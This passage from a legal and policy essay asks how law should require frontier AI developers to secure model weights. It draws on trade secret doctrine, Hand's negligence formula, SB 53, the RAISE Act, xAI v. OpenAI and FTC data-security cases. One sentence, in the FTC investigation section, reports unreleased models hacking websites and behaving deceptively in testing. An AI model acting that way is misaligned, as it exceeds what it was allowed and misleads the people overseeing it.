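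Stelling and colleagues found an earlier version of the problem in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, which let the companies consider competitors' practices when deciding how much protection was enough. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had created a similar danger without equivalent protection. The least careful company could thus have reduced the protection required at a more careful one.

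Competition can also raise the standard. Under its current policy, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and would cost it no more than it cost the competitor. This is close to a private version of Hand's rule, although Anthropic does not promise to delay a model while it catches up. For its most capable models, it does promise to delay its work until it has matched its competitors if there is strong evidence that all those with such models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk.

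These promises work only if developers can see one another's security, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information it would need. Outsiders lack it too. Without access to the company's systems, a critic can conclude only that a breach is probable, as in the forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. The post points out that a promise to stop corporate spies must cover any who work for Google, Microsoft or Amazon. That reading is fair, and it makes the promise demanding because developers keep weights on those companies' hardware. Only someone with inside knowledge could say whether Anthropic has met it.

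### What California and New York make public

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by people inside or outside the company, and how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law therefore makes developers describe the industry custom they claim to follow, but it does not specify which controls they must adopt.

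Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said in its announcement that its published framework covers how it protects model weights. Once several companies have published such descriptions, a court could compare them without needing competitors to testify.

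A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The fine gives the written promises some force, but it also gives developers a reason to word them cautiously. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" access controls than a promise to let no more than 20 people copy its weights. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

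SB 53 is less useful for learning about thefts. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, as Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill. But the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a spy who copied the weights and kept quiet about it. Anthropic (2026) has since proposed a federal definition that would include any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights. Those reports would give regulators a much better record of which precautions fail.

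The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to describe "reasonable" cybersecurity protections that would reduce the risk of unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. The governor signed the act in December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It is due to apply from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Developers will probably be able to publish much the same account of their security in both states.

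The European Union requires companies to do more than describe their practices. In a template for these frameworks, METR (2025) interprets the EU's Code of Practice as requiring developers to "meet and exceed" best practice. That standard is closer to Hand's approach than to average industry practice.

### Redactions

*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh 2025) examined bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois while legislators were still working on several of them. All four let developers redact whatever they considered necessary to protect their trade secrets when publishing documents, and none gave the state a procedure for challenging a redaction. Developers had to describe and justify what they removed, but only as far as they could without revealing the secret. California's bill did not let its attorney general request the full document, though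 officials in the other three states could.

The exemption can cover a method of testing or a way of organising security. Hattingh describes a new testing procedure so simple that a rival could copy it after hearing the basic idea. A company could lawfully redact the whole procedure, even if the public needed it to judge the model's safety. A company could also redact information that may not qualify for the exemption, knowing that anyone was unlikely to challenge the redaction in court.

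Under a standard based on custom, a court may want to know what other developers do before deciding whether one developer's measures are reasonable, but those other developers can withhold that information as a trade secret. Concern about losing legal protection can also limit what a company shows outside reviewers. Anthropic's policy gives them a nearly complete version of its risk reports, but allows the company to withhold information if sharing it would endanger its legal right to treat that information as confidential. Anthropic expects this to be uncommon, and a confidentiality agreement should usually remove the danger.

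Hattingh proposes barring companies from using trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to understand catastrophic risks, and letting the attorney general review and challenge redactions. He wants states to act early because courts have extended *Monsanto*'s reasoning to secrets that no government had explicitly promised to keep. In 2002, for example, the First Circuit struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products, because American law had long allowed tobacco companies to keep them secret.

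His proposals would help less with security than with safety testing, because a company could still redact details that would help an attacker. It should be able to, since publishing the location of every copy of the weights would make theft easier. But a developer can state which attackers it plans for, how many people can copy the weights and whether an outside team has tried to steal them, without helping a competent spy much. For more sensitive controls, a regulator could collect the details confidentially and publish only totals, such as how many developers require a second person to approve every copy. A court could then see whether a company had fallen behind the others, although it would still have to decide whether the others were doing enough.

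## Whose losses count, and what happens to an owner who fails the test

A court can decide whether a whole industry is doing enough by comparing the cost of extra security with the losses it would prevent. Judge Posner did this for Rockwell's drawings, but he weighed mostly Rockwell's own costs and benefits. Counting other people's losses can reverse the answer for model weights.

### The same precautions, two answers

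Suppose, with invented figures, that spending $150 million a year on precautions would cut the yearly chance of someone stealing a developer's weights from 6 per cent to 2 per cent. A theft would cost the developer $2 billion. The total cost to everyone, including the developer and the victims of any attacks carried out with the stolen model, would be $20 billion.

| | Counting the owner's losses | Counting everyone's losses |
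|---|---|---|
| Loss from one theft | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected yearly loss at 6 per cent | $120 million | $1.2 billion |
| Expected yearly loss at 2 per cent | $40 million | $400 million |
| Yearly saving | $80 million | $800 million |
| Yearly cost of the precautions | $150 million | $150 million |
| Worth buying? | No | Yes |

Buying the precautions would leave a developer $70 million a year worse off, but society as a whole, including the developer, would be $650 million a year better off. The precautions save more than they cost when a theft would cause more than $3.75 billion in losses ($150 million divided by 4 per cent).

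The developer would probably still buy some of these precautions. Suppose that $15 million of the spending would lower the risk from 6 to 4.5 per cent, and the other $135 million would lower it from 4.5 to 2 per cent. The first part saves the developer $30 million a year, which is more than it costs. The second saves the developer only $50 million, which is less than it costs, although it saves everyone together $500 million. A self-interested developer therefore takes real precautions but spends too little on them.

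Trade secret law counts the owner's losses. The phrase "reasonable under the circumstances" is broad enough for a judge to consider danger to other people, but no court did so in the trade secret decisions described so far. A dangerous model will often be valuable too, which narrows the gap between the precautions justified by the owner's losses and those justified by the danger to others. But the model's value may fall much faster than the danger. If rivals' newer products cut the owner's possible loss to $200 million, the same precautions would save the owner only $8 million a year, even if the old model could still help somebody make a biological weapon.

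### Judge Hand's formula

This arithmetic comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), another harbour case decided by Judge Learned Hand. On 4 January 1944, two men from a tug adjusted the ropes holding a row of barges to a Manhattan pier. The row broke loose soon afterwards, and one barge, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. The barge tipped over, lost its cargo of flour and sank. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left 21 hours earlier, so nobody was on board to notice the leak.

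Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

In the invented example, B is $150 million and L is either $2 billion or $20 billion. Hand defined P as the chance of an accident, but when a precaution leaves some risk, P should include only the risk it removes, so P here is 4 per cent. Using the full 6 per cent would not change either answer.

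B includes more than money. Hand wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", so an attendant could sometimes go ashore.

Hand included other people's losses in L. He derived the barge owner's duty from the injuries a loose barge might cause to the vessels around it. He then reasoned that an owner who would have been liable to others must also accept lower damages for harm to its own barge. A trade secret court can use the same formula, but it leaves harm to third parties out of L.

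### Losing the whole claim

The owner of the *Anna C* was careless but still recovered most of its losses. Hand allowed full damages for the collision but two thirds for the sinking, because an attendant could have prevented only the sinking.

A trade secret owner that fails the reasonable measures test loses the whole claim. The trial judge in *Rockwell v. DEV*, whose ruling Posner later reversed, reasoned that information is not a trade secret without reasonable precautions, so there is nothing to misappropriate. Suppose a company uses stolen weights and causes the developer a loss of $900 million. If the developer failed the test, the company would pay nothing under trade secret law, whereas it would still pay $600 million if a court instead reduced the damages by a third for the developer's carelessness.

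A developer that forfeits trade secret protection could still sue an employee for breaking a contract, or a hacker under computer crime law. But a rival that received the weights from the thief may not have signed a contract with the developer or hacked its systems, so the lost trade secret claim may have been the developer's only good claim against it.

Stricter courts therefore help thieves and the companies that buy from them. Strictness could also make the public less safe, because a developer that loses its claim also loses its best chance of a court order making a rival delete the stolen weights. A judge worried about dangerous models would have a good reason to forgive the developer's poor security.

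Judges have long disliked this defence. IPWatchdog (2022), a website on intellectual property, reports that one judge compared it to a car thief complaining that the driver had left the keys in the car. Under the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential legal summary from 1939, the owner's precautions were only one of six factors, which left judges free to rule against defendants who had behaved badly. Courts began to examine precautions more closely in the 1980s, as states adopted statutes that made them a requirement. But defendants who use this defence are still asking a judge to let them off because the owner was careless, as Linwei Ding's lawyers did when they criticised Google's labelling.

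The reasonable measures test determines only whether an owner can recover from a thief, and a careless owner recovers nothing, so the lenient precedents are unsurprising.

### Doubts about the secrecy requirement

Some scholars question why the law requires precautions at all. Varadarajan points out in the *Hastings Law Journal* that landowners do not have to fence their property to own it. She adds that earlier scholarship had not convincingly justified the precautions requirement.

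The puzzle is greater because trade secret law is traditionally justified as a way to save companies from spending too much on secrecy. Pedraza-Fariña, in *Spill Your (Trade) Secrets*, describes this theory in order to challenge it, arguing that new ideas in fast-moving fields often come from informal sharing between companies. The theory explains DuPont's missing roof well but fits model weights badly, because the developer in the invented example spends too little from the public's point of view. A law meant to reduce spending on secrecy would not correct that.

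Robert Bone, a law professor at the University of Texas, goes further. His paper *The (Still) Shaky Foundations of Trade Secret Law* (2014) defends his 1998 argument that there is no convincing justification for a body of trade secret law separate from other legal theories. He would protect secret information mostly through contract. The secrecy requirement would then lose most of its importance, because a court would ask what the defendant promised and whether he kept the promise.

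Bone's approach would remove an awkward feature of present law. An engineer who broke a contractual promise about model weights could no longer escape liability by pointing to an unlocked server. But contracts do not bind hackers or foreign spies, so other laws would have to deal with them. A contract between a developer and its staff also would not oblige the developer to protect anyone else.

Others defend trade secret law. Risch, in the *Marquette Intellectual Property Law Review*, argues that its added benefits over contract and tort law outweigh its added costs. In *Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, Mark Lemley of Stanford answers Bone by treating trade secrets as a form of intellectual property. Lemley would treat reasonable efforts as evidence that the information was secret, not as a separate requirement.

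Lemley's version would work well in lawsuits against thieves, because a developer would rarely lose for having inadequate security. The *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, a later legal summary, similarly suggests that evidence of specific precautions may be unnecessary when value and secrecy are clear, as they are for unreleased weights. But if developers can win more easily without good security, trade secret law gives them less reason to improve it.

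### Rowe's higher duty of care

In *Contributory Negligence, Technology, and Trade Secrets* (2009), Elizabeth Rowe, then at the University of Florida, argues that courts should expect more of owners. She borrows from the part of accident law that deals with people who fail to protect themselves. An owner chooses how to store its secrets and usually knows the risks better than a court does. Rowe argues that an owner that ignores a foreseeable method of electronic theft should not recover.

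Rowe's examples show why she thought digital theft was foreseeable. In one, an employee took the equivalent of 1.5 million pages on two small USB drives. But courts still tended to ask about guards, badges and confidentiality agreements. Rowe proposed that they also consider the nature of the industry, how the owner stored its secrets, which measures it took and the known risks of those choices. A developer could hardly object to these questions about its weights, because it decides where every authorised copy goes.

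Rowe also found the decisions inconsistent. One court accepted a password-protected website, licensing agreements and care at trade shows as sufficient, while another found passwords and encrypted email inadequate without further measures. In *Indecision*, Meade makes the same complaint about rulings within a single jurisdiction. A clearer set of questions could reduce this inconsistency, but it would not tell a developer how much security to buy.

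A stricter decision that Rowe describes, *Diamond Power v. Davidson*, shows a possible drawback of her approach. The company had confidentiality agreements, passwords, a firewall and physical security, but the court found its efforts to protect a 900-page electronic file inadequate. The company had not labelled the file, told employees directly that it was confidential or tracked its use. The court's criticisms were fair, but the ruling benefited an employee who had copied company files to his home computer after accepting a job with the company's main competitor.

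Critics can object that an owner's carelessness should not excuse a deliberate theft. Rowe replies that liability for misappropriation is closer to negligence, because a company can be liable for acquiring a secret that it merely had reason to know someone had obtained improperly. This reply is good when the defendant is a careless recipient but weak when the defendant is the thief.

Reducing damages would be fairer than Rowe's complete bar on recovery. Most American states now do this in ordinary negligence cases, and Hand did it for the *Anna C*. A developer would then pay for its poor security without letting the thief keep everything. But reduced damages would still count only the developer's losses. Rowe notes some overlap with the economic idea of placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When weights are stolen, that is probably the developer, but losing a lawsuit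 against the thief would not make the developer pay for the harm to strangers.

### What a judgment can do after a theft

An owner also has to notice the theft before it can sue. Rowe describes a researcher at IDEXX, a maker of veterinary tests, who sent her employer's secret files to a competitor while looking for a new job. The company found out only because she accidentally sent one of the emails to her supervisor a day after she resigned. If a spy copied a model's weights and used them on a private server, the owner might never find out.

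The owner must then reach someone who can pay or return the file. A judge in 1995 worried that an anonymous or penniless person could destroy a secret by posting it online, "leaving no one to hold liable for the misappropriation". A foreign intelligence service could pay, but an American developer would have little hope of collecting. If the thief gave the weights to a company with assets in the United States, the developer could sue that company, but would need to show that the company had knowingly obtained or used them.

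### xAI v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's xAI failed to meet that last requirement in its case against OpenAI. It sued in September 2025, alleging that engineers who left for OpenAI had taken confidential information, including source code. In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but let xAI try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as finding that the complaint did "not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". It pointed instead to eight employees who had left xAI at around the same time.

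The second version focused on Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), xAI said OpenAI wanted secrets about xAI's Grok 4 model because OpenAI was behind in training techniques that Li understood. OpenAI answered that it had never employed Li or acquired xAI's secrets. Li, whom xAI is suing separately, has denied wrongdoing.

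Lin dismissed this version too, on 15 June 2026, and did not allow another attempt. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose confidential information, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have disclosed any. She reasoned that asking candidates about their past work was routine, and that a different ruling could expose employers to liability whenever they did it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026) adds that she thought the complaint described, at most, passive receipt of information, which is not misappropriation under the federal statute.

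Lin ruled on what xAI had alleged and did not have to decide whether the allegations were true (heise online, *AI secrets*, 2026). The ruling did not depend on how well xAI had guarded its secrets, so perfect security would not have saved the claim. The rule makes sense for hiring, since engineers could hardly change jobs if every interview risked a lawsuit. But it leaves an owner in a difficult position when the evidence it needs is on a competitor's computers, because the owner must make a plausible claim before it can demand that evidence.

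MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported on 13 July that xAI had given notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, which appears not to have ruled by early December. OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal expenses, which would require finding that xAI had sued in bad faith.

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July, makes the kind of allegation that Lin found missing. According to The Next Web, Apple claims that OpenAI's chief hardware officer, a former Apple executive, told Apple employees interviewing for jobs to bring designs and prototypes to "show and tell" sessions. If Apple can prove that, it will have evidence of conduct by OpenAI itself as well as by the people OpenAI hired.

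Even if xAI had survived the motion to dismiss, it would have had to prove that OpenAI used its secrets. The law firm Beck Reed Riden asks in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* how anyone could show that one stolen file or method had shaped anything inside a frontier model. Use of stolen weights is easier to prove, because an expert can compare two files number by number. But if a rival used stolen weights to produce training data for a new model and then deleted them, the new model's weights might look nothing like the originals.

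These hurdles make forfeiture a weak threat. Suppose a developer would notice half of all thefts, could reach the taker or recipient in 40 per cent of those cases, and could prove half of the resulting claims. One theft in ten would then lead to a successful case. If each success were worth $500 million and the yearly chance of theft were 6 per cent, the right to sue would be worth $3 million a year, too little to justify spending $150 million a year to preserve it.

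### Turning the test into a public duty

Lawmakers could keep the word "reasonable", but they would have to change almost everything around it:

| | Trade secret test | Public duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who is owed the precautions | Nobody, since they are a condition of the owner's own claim | The people a stolen model could harm |
| Which losses count | The owner's | Everyone's |
| Who enforces it | The owner or a prosecutor, after a theft | A regulator that can inspect and order repairs before one |
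| What follows from failure | The thief may escape liability | The developer pays a penalty, and the thief stays liable |

A duty owed to the public could let victims sue, but they would have difficulty proving their claims. A hospital, for example, would have to show that its attackers used a stolen model and could not have done the same damage with one they obtained lawfully. A regulator would need to show only that the developer's security was inadequate.

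Counting everyone's losses would often be easier than it sounds. In the invented example, the test gives the same result for any total above $3.75 billion, so it doesn't matter that nobody can say with confidence whether the theft of a particular model would cost $10 billion or $40 billion. A regulator could publish a rough figure for each level of capability, so that developers and courts would not have to produce rival estimates every time. The chance of theft may be harder to estimate, because there are too few known thefts to calculate it from.

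Enforcement before a theft also allows smaller fines. The developer in the example saves $70 million a year by refusing the precautions. If the only penalty were a fine on careless developers after a theft, and the yearly chance of theft were 6 per cent, the fine would have to exceed about $1.2 billion to make the precautions worth buying. It would have to exceed about $2.3 billion if the regulator discovered only half of the thefts. A company might be unable to pay that much, and courts might be reluctant to impose it. If an inspector reliably found the weakness every year, a yearly fine of a little over $70 million would be enough. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would barely affect the developer's calculation.

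The penalty should fall on the developer without helping the thief. A law could prevent someone who stole a developer's weights from using the developer's breach of its public duty as a defence. It could also let prosecutors prove a theft of weights without having to show that the owner took reasonable measures to protect them.

Developers would probably complain that "reasonable measures" is too vague to support a large fine. Rowe notes that a federal court has held that the phrase is not unconstitutionally vague in the criminal trade secret statute. But the defendant in that case was accused of trying to get someone else's secrets. A developer trying in good faith to work out how much security to buy would be a more sympathetic challenger. Lawmakers could address the complaint by having the regulator publish guidance or issue a warning before the first fine.

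### The commercial reasons to guard weights

A developer might reply that it needs no public duty because its weights are among its most valuable assets. A theft could give a rival the product of years of research, frighten customers and invite harsh regulation. The developer's own loss might then exceed $3.75 billion, in which case it would buy all the precautions in the example without any law. AI companies do seem to take their secrets seriously. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say these companies are turning to litigation as a powerful tool against competitors and former employees.

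This argument is strongest when the likely thief is a competitor, because the developer would lose sales. An intelligence service that wanted a model for hacking might never sell access to it, so the developer could keep its customers while other people suffered the attacks. If nobody discovered the theft, the developer would not lose its reputation either.

Having valuable secrets does not guarantee good security. Sachdev quotes Rowe's 2016 observation that many companies do not invest enough in cybersecurity and that connected networks can share a vulnerability. Rowe was writing about companies in general, and a frontier developer has more money and more to lose than most. But if its security is weak, the companies connected to it can still bear some of the losses.

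Commercial incentives should therefore lead developers to buy the cheaper precautions, such as the $15 million part of the hypothetical package, and a regulator would add little by requiring them. Regulation would matter most for the other $135 million of precautions, which would mainly protect people outside the company.

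## What data security and defence regulation show about standards and rules

American regulators have enforced both flexible security standards and prescriptive rules for about two decades. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, expects companies to take reasonable measures to protect customers' data, while card networks, electricity regulators and the Pentagon use detailed lists of requirements. Their records are the closest available evidence of how a public duty to secure model weights might work.

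### Wyndham's three breaches

The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" but doesn't name any security measures. Since 2005, the FTC has applied this prohibition to companies whose poor security exposed customers' data. Most settled, but the hotel company Wyndham fought its case. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), it argued before the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, that it had never received fair notice of which measures the law required.

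Hackers broke into Wyndham's network three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took payment card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The agency alleged that hotels stored card numbers in readable text and that one hotel's system accepted "micros" as both username and password. Another hotel's operating system had gone more than three years without a security update. Wyndham also failed to look for the malware from the first attack, and the hackers used it again in the second.

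Under Judge Ambro's opinion, Wyndham's own argument reduced the notice it was owed. Wyndham had repeatedly insisted that no FTC rule or decision on cybersecurity deserved the court's deference. In that case, he reasoned, the court was interpreting an ordinary statute for itself, and Wyndham was entitled to notice only of what the statute meant. If the court had been deferring to the agency's interpretation, Wyndham might have been entitled to know that interpretation with "ascertainable certainty", a much harder test for the government to meet.

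The statute passed the easier test because it sets out what companies must weigh. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Ambro wrote that, for security, this means comparing the probability and size of the harm with the cost of stronger protection. This comparison is close to Judge Hand's formula, and it includes the customers' losses as well as the company's. Ambro accepted that some cases would be borderline but held that a company is not entitled to a law precise enough to "eliminate all close calls".

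He also pointed to material that Wyndham could have read. The FTC's 2007 security guide advised against many of the alleged practices, and its 2006 complaint against CardSystems, a payment processor, made allegations that closely matched those against Wyndham.

The decision is good evidence that a legislature could require "reasonable" security of AI developers without a court striking the law down as too vague. It is less helpful in hard cases. The court assumed that the FTC's allegations were true and did not decide whether Wyndham had broken the law. The alleged failings were also basic, such as having no firewall at all at critical points. A developer that let 60 people copy its weights, where RAND would allow 20, could not tell from this decision whether its security was reasonable. Ambro noted that some civil penalties may call for clearer notice, which is another reason to publish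 guidance before imposing very large fines.

### LabMD's unenforceable order

Around 2005, against company policy, somebody installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer at LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory. The manager had set her documents folder to be shared. From July 2007 to May 2008, the folder held a 1,718-page file with the personal details of 9,300 people. Anyone on the LimeWire network, which usually had at least two million users online, could download it. A security company called Tiversa downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

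In 2016, the FTC ordered LabMD to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The Eleventh Circuit threw the order out as unenforceable in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). Judge Tjoflat imagined the FTC trying to enforce it. The agency's expert would testify that a reasonable programme needs some measure, x, and an equally qualified expert for LabMD would testify that it does not. The judge would have no basis in the order for choosing between them, so the FTC could not prove a violation by the clear and convincing evidence that contempt of court requires. If the judge ordered x anyway, the FTC could come back for y and then z, until the court was helping to run LabMD's business.

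Tjoflat objected to an open-ended command about future conduct, because disobeying such an order carries severe penalties. He assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence had broken the law, so the ruling does not establish that "reasonable" security is too vague to enforce. He thought the FTC might have obtained an enforceable order if it had told LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs.

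Under these two decisions, a regulator can accuse a company of unreasonable security, but its order to improve must be specific. For model weights, the order matters more than the accusation, because nobody can recall weights once they leak. A regulator that found 200 test accounts able to send out a model's weights would have to order a limit on their combined output, not "reasonable" account security. An agency whose engineers had examined the system could write such an order without much trouble.

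The delay is a bigger problem. LabMD's file was exposed until 2008, the FTC issued its complaint in 2013, and the court ruled in 2018, after LabMD had closed. A frontier model would be obsolete long before such a case ended.

### The FTC's new orders

After losing to LabMD, the FTC held a hearing on its data security orders and then rewrote them. *New and improved*, an article in a University of North Carolina law journal, quotes the agency as saying it was "mindful" of the decision. Hunton's *FTC Points to Three Key Changes* notes that seven orders from 2019 reflect the new approach.

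The FTC's *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020) explains that the agency's orders still require a comprehensive security programme but now add specific safeguards against the problems in each complaint. These safeguards include yearly staff training, access controls, encryption and a system for installing software updates. The orders also make senior executives and boards responsible for security.

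The third change gives the FTC more control over outside assessors. LabMD's order had required an independent assessment every two years for 20 years, but LabMD could have hired anyone with one of several professional qualifications, and it had to send the FTC later reports only on request. Under the new orders, the FTC approves each assessor and reconsiders its approval every two years, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC announces improvements to FTC orders in data security cases* (2020). Assessors must also give the agency documents that support their conclusions. These requirements make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient assessor, which would be a real risk if a few rich AI developers were the assessors' only customers.

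The FTC's orders now combine a general duty with specific measures, much like a fixed minimum with a broader duty above it. The FTC made this change because a court had made the old wording hard to enforce, not because anyone had measured which orders prevented more breaches. A company receives its list of specific measures only after the FTC has taken action against it, which may be too late to protect model weights.

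### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is now examining two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, under the same statute. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported on 15 October 2026 that an agency spokesperson had confirmed the subpoenas, part of an investigation that began in the summer. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands are more than 50 pages each and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The subpoenas followed several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in testing.

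On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that, according to a spokesperson, people at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC appears not to have filed a complaint against either company by early December, and none of these reports mentions stolen weights.

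The investigation shows that a regulator can demand a frontier developer's internal security records without a new law. Using the FTC Act to protect weights would be harder, because the agency would have to show actual or likely injury to consumers, and the victims of a stolen model might be a foreign hospital or a government department. The agency might have a stronger claim for deception if a developer had told customers that its weights were more secure than they were. The FTC made a similar claim against Wyndham, whose privacy policy had promised encryption and firewalls.

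### Payment cards

The Wyndham case was about the meaning of "unfair", but the company's December 2015 settlement with the FTC relied on a list of security requirements. Wyndham had to undergo yearly audits of how it protected card data, and the audits had to conform to the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) or something comparable. If Wyndham obtained the necessary certifications, the settlement treated it as having met its general security duty, much as Ohio's safe harbour rewards companies for following a recognised framework.

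The major card companies created the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and businesses that accept cards must follow it under their contracts with banks. It has 12 main requirements, divided into hundreds of specific ones. The largest merchants undergo a yearly assessment, usually by an approved outside firm, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire.

Verizon, which sells these assessments, has published the best-known compliance figures. The share of companies meeting every requirement at an interim assessment was 11 per cent in 2012, 55 per cent in 2016, 28 per cent in 2019 and 43 per cent in 2020. Interim assessments take place before a company has fixed the problems the assessor found, so they reflect its everyday security better than the final certificate does.

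Certified companies have suffered some of the largest card thefts. Target received its certification in September 2013. Within about two months, hackers had used a contractor's stolen login to enter its network, and they took 40 million card numbers. Heartland, a payment processor, passed its assessment in 2008, the year hackers stole data on more than 100 million cards.

The card industry has traditionally answered that investigators have never found a breached company fully compliant at the time of the breach. Verizon reported the same about its own investigations. Suppose 40 per cent of companies were compliant and compliance made no difference. The chance that 20 breached companies would all be non-compliant would then be 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. So either compliance protects companies very well, or investigators who already know about a theft nearly always find a missed requirement.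 The Target and Heartland cases suggest that the second explanation accounts for much of the pattern. A developer that lost its weights a month after passing an inspection could likewise expect investigators to find that it had missed a requirement.

### The power grid

Electric utilities in the United States must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection rules of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, known as NERC CIP. Many of these rules set numerical limits. For its more important systems, a utility must check for new security updates at least every 35 days, and then has another 35 days to install them or plan how to manage the risk. It must cut off a dismissed employee's access within 24 hours. Regional auditors visit the most important operators about every three years, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

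A utility could leave a known flaw open for 70 days without breaking the rule on updates, whereas RAND recommends that an AI developer at SL3 install critical updates on staff devices within two days. Some of this difference is justified, because restarting grid equipment is riskier than restarting a laptop. Still, an inspector can check compliance with a fixed deadline just as easily when the deadline is too lax.

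The first version of the rules let each utility decide which of its assets were critical. In April 2009, NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, told the industry that only 29 per cent of the companies owning power plants had reported any. Some of the others may have had none to report, since many power plants are small. But a company that identified no critical assets escaped most of the rules, so it had a strong reason not to look hard. NERC later replaced the utilities' judgement with fixed criteria, such as a plant's generating capacity, which have applied since 2016. The EU's Code of Practice carries a similar risk where it lets developers decide which attackers to expect.

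Auditors find violations. In 2019, NERC announced a $10 million penalty against one company for 127 violations. It withheld the company's name, and since 2020 regulators have kept such cases almost entirely confidential. This secrecy keeps attackers from learning which utilities are weak, but it also prevents outside researchers from measuring whether the rules work.

Hackers have caused too few blackouts worldwide to settle the question. American agencies warned in 2024 that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had broken into companies in several critical industries, including energy, and had stayed in some victims' networks for at least five years. The warning shows that a state can go unnoticed for years in an industry that inspectors visit regularly. It doesn't prove that NERC's rules failed, because the agencies described break-ins mainly to ordinary office networks, while the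 rules concentrate on the systems that run the grid.

### Defence contractors

From the end of 2017, defence contractors that held sensitive unclassified information had to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST. The Pentagon mostly relied on contractors' own word that they complied. In early 2018, Chinese government hackers stole 614 gigabytes of material on undersea warfare from a Navy contractor, according to *The Washington Post*. That is more than half the size of a one-terabyte weight file. In 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently using required protections such as two-factor logins.

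The government scores contractors from −203 to 110 on the 110 requirements. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct its official score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. In 2025, it paid $4.6 million to settle the Justice Department's claims.

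The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which section 1513 will extend to the Pentagon's AI systems, keeps the 110 requirements but changes who checks that contractors meet them. Contractors with the least sensitive information still assess themselves. Many contractors subject to the 110 requirements will need a certificate from an approved outside assessor every three years. Government staff will assess the contractors with the most sensitive work.

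The Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment would cost about $105,000 for a small company and $118,000 for a larger one. Those figures exclude the cost of the security measures themselves, because contractors were already required to have them. For a frontier developer, $118,000 would be trivial, at about 0.15 per cent of the reported cost of training GPT-4. Hiring an elite team to attack its systems would cost far more.

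CMMC began with the defence authorisation act for the 2020 fiscal year, but the Pentagon finalised it only in the autumn of 2025. Crowell reports that many contractors were still unprepared. In a 2025 survey commissioned by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, only 1 per cent of contractors felt fully ready. Outside certification was not due to become a common contract requirement until November 2026, so nobody can yet compare thefts at certified and uncertified contractors.

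The act that contains section 1513 also directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Guidance can appear years before a certification scheme, but developers don't have to follow it.

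### Studies of hospitals

Healthcare has better statistics because American law requires hospitals to disclose many breaches. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) used a survival model, which estimates how breach risk changes over time. Organisations that invested in security before a failure had lower breach rates than those that invested in response to one. Pressure from regulators weakened the benefit of investing early, and Kwon and Johnson concluded that voluntary investments had more effect than involuntary ones.

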